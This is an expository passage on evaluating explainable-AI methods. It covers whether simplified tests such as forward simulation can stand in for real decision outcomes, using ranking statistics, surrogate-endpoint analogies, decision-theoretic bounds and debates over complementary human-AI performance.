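*How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* reports that drug researchers found Prentice's condition hard to verify within one trial, mainly because of low statistical power. They began pooling many trials to check whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. The equivalent for explanations is to measure several designs on both the simplified test and the real decision, then compare the two rankings.

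A simplified test that measured nothing relevant would still rank two designs correctly half the time, so a study of only two designs can't validate a test. A wrong ranking in such a study is also only weak evidence against the test, because a fairly good test that ranked 75% of pairs correctly would still get the pair wrong in a quarter of these studies.

| Designs | Pairs to compare | Chance that a useless test ranks every pair correctly |
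|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 6 | 4.2% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.8% |

The ten pairs from five designs are not independent, because a test that ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. Of the 120 possible orders of five designs, one has every pair right and four have exactly one pair wrong, so a test that ranked designs at random would get at least nine pairs right 4.2% of the time (5 in 120). It would get at least eight right 11.7% of the time. Results from five designs would therefore support a simplified test only if it ranked at least nine of the ten pairs correctly.

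The designs must also differ enough for the experiment to rank them. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, reliably detecting a 3-point difference between two designs takes about 175 people per design. Five designs on two tasks would need about 1,750 people, and more if any two designs differed by less than 3 points.

It is unclear whether anyone has run such an experiment. Hase and Bansal compared five methods in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, using over 2,100 responses, but in both of their tasks people predicted a model's output, either for the original input or for an altered one. Even these two similar tests sometimes gave different results. On tabular data, LIME helped with both, while an explanation based on a typical example helped only with the altered inputs.

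The apartment experiments came closer, testing four versions of the model on both tasks. Someone choosing a display by prediction scores would have correctly identified the one showing all eight weights as the worst, but would also have favoured the one showing two weights, which people used no better than a black box. Casolin and colleagues also measured four conditions on both tasks, but their prediction task had only four pictures.

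### What changes between the test and the job

A simplified test usually differs from real use in several ways at once. Researchers have deliberately varied some of these differences, while others changed along with something else or remain suspected causes.

| Difference | What researchers have tried | What is still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Making people stop and think before they follow advice | Whether attention caused the reversal in the food study |
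| Incentives | Paying 1 cent or 50 cents for a correct maze | Whether pay changes which explanation does best |
| Expertise | Giving wrong explanations of bird pictures to experts and non-experts | Whether lay people and professionals do best with the same design |
| Base rate | Showing fraud analysts 50% fraud in one study and 15% in another, along with other changes | How much the analysts' behaviour depended on the rate |
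| Cost of errors | Recalculating the fraud results with different costs | Whether analysts would decide differently if told the costs |
| Feedback | Comparing experiments that gave feedback with others that did not | Whether feedback itself makes explanations useful |

These differences undermine a simplified test only if they change the ranking of the designs. In the maze experiment, higher bonuses made people accept fewer wrong answers, but the drawn path still helped. A lab study with low pay might therefore exaggerate overreliance but still show which explanation works best.

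The base rate is more dangerous because it can change the ranking even if people behave identically, as the recalculated results of the 2021 fraud study showed. An experimenter can correct for this by reporting accuracy separately for each kind of case and recalculating overall accuracy at the real base rate.

Expertise may also change how methods rank. Baer and colleagues describe Morrison and colleagues' bird experiment, in which wrong explanations reduced accuracy most among non-experts. A test on lay people could therefore reject a method whose occasional errors an ornithologist would ignore.

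Buçinca and colleagues proposed that attention caused the reversal in the food study. Their later experiments with forcing designs show that an interface can change how people respond to advice, but those experiments had no prediction task. To test the proposal directly, researchers would have to vary how closely people study the explanations in both the prediction and decision tasks and see whether the preferences still reverse.

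### Whether people must be able to predict the AI

Baer and colleagues call success at forward simulation "a minimal requirement". If an explanation can't help people predict the AI's output in a controlled setting, where they have no other knowledge to rely on, it is unlikely to improve decisions in practice. Drug researchers have a similar condition called causal necessity. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* defines it to mean that a treatment can affect the outcome only if it has also affected the surrogate. If forward simulation met this condition, a researcher could safely discard any explanation design that failed the simulation test.

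The maze experiments suggest that testing whether people can predict an AI's answer does not show whether an explanation helps them reject wrong answers. A drawn path made people much less likely to accept a wrong exit, but it gave them no information about which exit the AI would name in the next maze. The second point is an inference from how the mazes worked, since nobody asked participants to make that prediction. Asking them to predict the AI's answer for the same maze would not be a better test, because the path leads straight to the exit the AI chose.

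Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defends explanations that argue for why an answer is valid, even if the model reached it some other way. His view appears in *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), the report of an expert seminar on evaluation. He would judge such an explanation by whether its facts are correct, its reasoning is accurate, users can understand it, and it helps them predict other answers. Only the last criterion resembles forward simulation.

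Baer and colleagues' claim is more plausible for feature attributions, which contain only information about the model. People who can't tell from a heatmap which features the AI used won't notice that it used the wrong ones. But a heatmap can also help by drawing attention to the important part of a case. Some readers of beer reviews said the highlighted words helped them read faster, which didn't require understanding the model.

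Failing a prediction test counts heavily against an explanation only if the explanation is meant to help people by improving their understanding of the model. If it is meant to expose the AI's mistakes, a more suitable test is to ask people whether the AI is right about the case in front of them. When there are only two possible answers, answering that question is the same as making the decision, so the simplified test doesn't save the researcher much.

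### What simplified tests are still good for

A simplified test can sometimes justify dropping a design. In the heatmap experiment by Baer and colleagues, the heatmap was the only useful clue participants had, and nobody predicted the AI well when the highlighting was 70% correct or worse. That result is enough to reject such a heatmap for that task without a hospital trial.

Researchers can screen even earlier with software. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) proposes training a program to do the intended task from the information in the explanation. If the program can't learn the task, that suggests the information is missing. Success is weaker evidence that people could use the explanation, since a program can handle far more numbers than a person. The paper advises researchers to discount the result when explanations are complex, and to check separately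 that the explanation is faithful to the model.

A simplified test can also isolate a cause. Earlier experiments with wrong explanations measured the accuracy of decisions, so they couldn't show whether people had misunderstood the AI or stopped trusting it. Baer and colleagues removed trust from the task by asking participants only for predictions. They also found that 23 of the 200 participants described the coloured region but never mentioned the graph beneath it, which suggests these people struggled with the format. The researchers propose varying the AI's correctness and the explanation's correctness separately, to see whether people notice when an accurate explanation reveals bad reasoning.

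Sometimes the goal is to understand the model. A developer who wants to fix it, or an auditor who must say how it will treat new cases, needs to predict what it will do. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both how well people understand a system and how well they think they do, because overconfident people may use it too much. User ratings are useful here when compared with test results. In the heatmap experiment, only that comparison revealed how many people felt they understood an AI whose behavior they could barely predict.

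Even perfect prediction can leave an auditor with a false belief, though. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a simple example. Suppose that a measurement X₁ equals the quantity of interest Y minus a disturbance X₂, which has nothing to do with Y. The best model adds the two:

X₁ + X₂ = Y

If Y is 5 and X₂ is 2, then X₁ is 3 and the model's output is 5. If Y is 5 and X₂ is 4, then X₁ is 1 and the output is still 5. Someone who knew that both weights were 1 could predict every output, but would be wrong to conclude that X₂ is evidence about Y, because the model uses X₂ only to cancel the disturbance in X₁.

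A model that predicts a disease from blood pressure might also use age, even if the disease is equally common at all ages. Blood pressure changes with age, so the model can use age to correct the reading. Haufe and colleagues show that many popular explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, assign importance to such features even though they aren't associated with the outcome on their own. They ask researchers to define formally what question an explanation should answer before evaluating it.

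### Working out the best possible gain beforehand

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose starting with the decision instead of the explanation. They use decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty, to calculate the most anyone could gain from the information in each case. An explanation can't help if that maximum is zero.

Their main example is a doctor who must decide whether to order a biopsy. The decision is worth 1 if the doctor orders one and the patient has the disease, 0 if the patient doesn't, and 0.5 if the doctor orders none. Suppose, with made-up risks, that 40% of patients have the disease. Without any information about individual patients, the best policy is to order no biopsies, for an average of 0.5. Now suppose that X-rays divide the patients into two equal groups with risks of 70% and 10%. An ideal doctor would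 order biopsies for the first group only and average

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6

The X-rays are worth 0.1, so no explanation could help a doctor gain more than that over the simple policy. Guo, Ustun and Hullman used real hospital records to estimate a possible gain of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the simple policy achieves.

They calculate three values:

| Value | How to calculate it | Needs people? |
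|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | Ideal decisions with the case details, minus the best fixed policy | No |
| Human-complementary | Ideal decisions with the case details, minus the best use of people's unaided decisions | Yes, without explanations |
| Behavioural | People's results with the explanation, minus their results without it | Yes, in a randomised experiment |

They also prove that the limit on the fraud analysts' explanations applies to any explanation computed from the case details and the AI's prediction. An ideal agent who already has both gains nothing from such an explanation, so it can help only people who don't make full use of that information.

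Guo, Ustun and Hullman then reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and their unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the possible gain. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 points. In the other, Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer and book reviews, the explanations contained almost nothing that people's own judgements had missed, and had effects ranging from a 2-point loss to a 1-point gain. Someone who had done the calculation beforehand could have predicted that the explanations would not help there.

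The reanalysis supports the method only modestly, because the researchers knew both results before they started, and even a useless method would put two tasks in the right order half the time. In the hotel review task, highlighting random words improved accuracy by 7 points, nearly as much as LIME did, although random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake. Most of LIME's gain must therefore have come from something the calculation doesn't measure.

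The theoretic value also can't rank explanations, since it depends only on the task. Guo, Ustun and Hullman can calculate how much each explanation reveals on its own, but they caution that this ranking may not match the explanations' usefulness in practice. This is partly because the ideal agent doesn't need the same help as people. It could solve any maze instantly, so a drawn path wouldn't help it, but the path was among the most helpful explanations tested on people.

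This difference also underlies their dispute with Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations help only when people can use them to check the answer. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reply that an explanation can help without revealing anything about the right answer in a particular case. For instance, a notice that the AI is often wrong could prompt people to rely on their own knowledge. That is a good counterexample if the notice counts as an explanation, but it doesn't show that feature attributions have a similar effect.

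The calculation can also guide the design of an explanation. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) modified SHAP to show which features contribute information that people's decisions missed. In an experiment with crowdworkers, ordinary SHAP reduced errors compared with people working alone, and adding the modified version reduced them further. Because the baseline was people working alone, this shows augmentation but not complementary performance, which would require people with AI to outperform both people alone and the AI alone.

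### Whether complementary performance is the right goal

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that complementary performance, which Fok and Weld call "the holy grail", is a poor yardstick by itself, for four reasons. It comes with little theory of how a person and an AI should combine their judgements. Researchers can establish it only afterwards, once they know the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to follow the AI today. It measures only relative accuracy, and it ignores the size and cost of the gain.

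A team achieves complementary performance when it is more accurate than both the people alone and the AI alone, even if its accuracy is low. If people are right 30% of the time, the AI 35% and the team 40%, the team meets this standard. If people are right 90% of the time, the AI 99% and the team 98%, it doesn't, but a patient would still choose the second team. A team with good average accuracy can also do worse than the AI alone for some group of patients.

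Ferrario and colleagues still want to keep complementary performance, in which a human and an AI together outperform either one alone, but as evidence instead of as a goal. They draw on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A patient can reasonably accept a diagnosis if the doctor and the AI together form a reliable process, and a record of complementary performance is one sign that they do. Other signs include proper validation, trained users and continued monitoring. Complementary performance isn't necessary for reliability, since nobody can outperform a perfect AI, and it isn't sufficient, since a team can outperform two bad members and still be bad.

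People also judge doctors' reliability from their records, which answers the complaint that the measure relies on past results. It is less clear why a patient who knows the team's accuracy should care about complementary performance. A team that is right 98% of the time is equally reliable whether the AI alone would have scored 97% or 99%. Comparing the team with the AI alone matters more to a hospital deciding whether to keep both the doctor and the AI.

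Complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone, is a particularly harsh standard for an explanation because it may not be realistically achievable. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows, in a mathematical model, that it is possible only if an improving AI becomes good enough to help people before it becomes good enough to replace them. The more the AI's information overlaps with theirs, the narrower the range of AI abilities that meet this condition. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that current models' errors don't naturally complement people's on real forecasting questions, and that prompting the models to make different errors had little effect.

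When people with explanations fail to beat the AI in an experiment, the cause may be the pairing of person and AI more than the explanations. Comparing the explanations with a confidence baseline avoids this problem. Where the law requires a person to decide, Fok and Weld accept that matching a better AI can be a reasonable aim. There, an explanation that moved doctors from 5 points below the AI to 1 point below it would be a success, even though the team still fell short of complementary performance.
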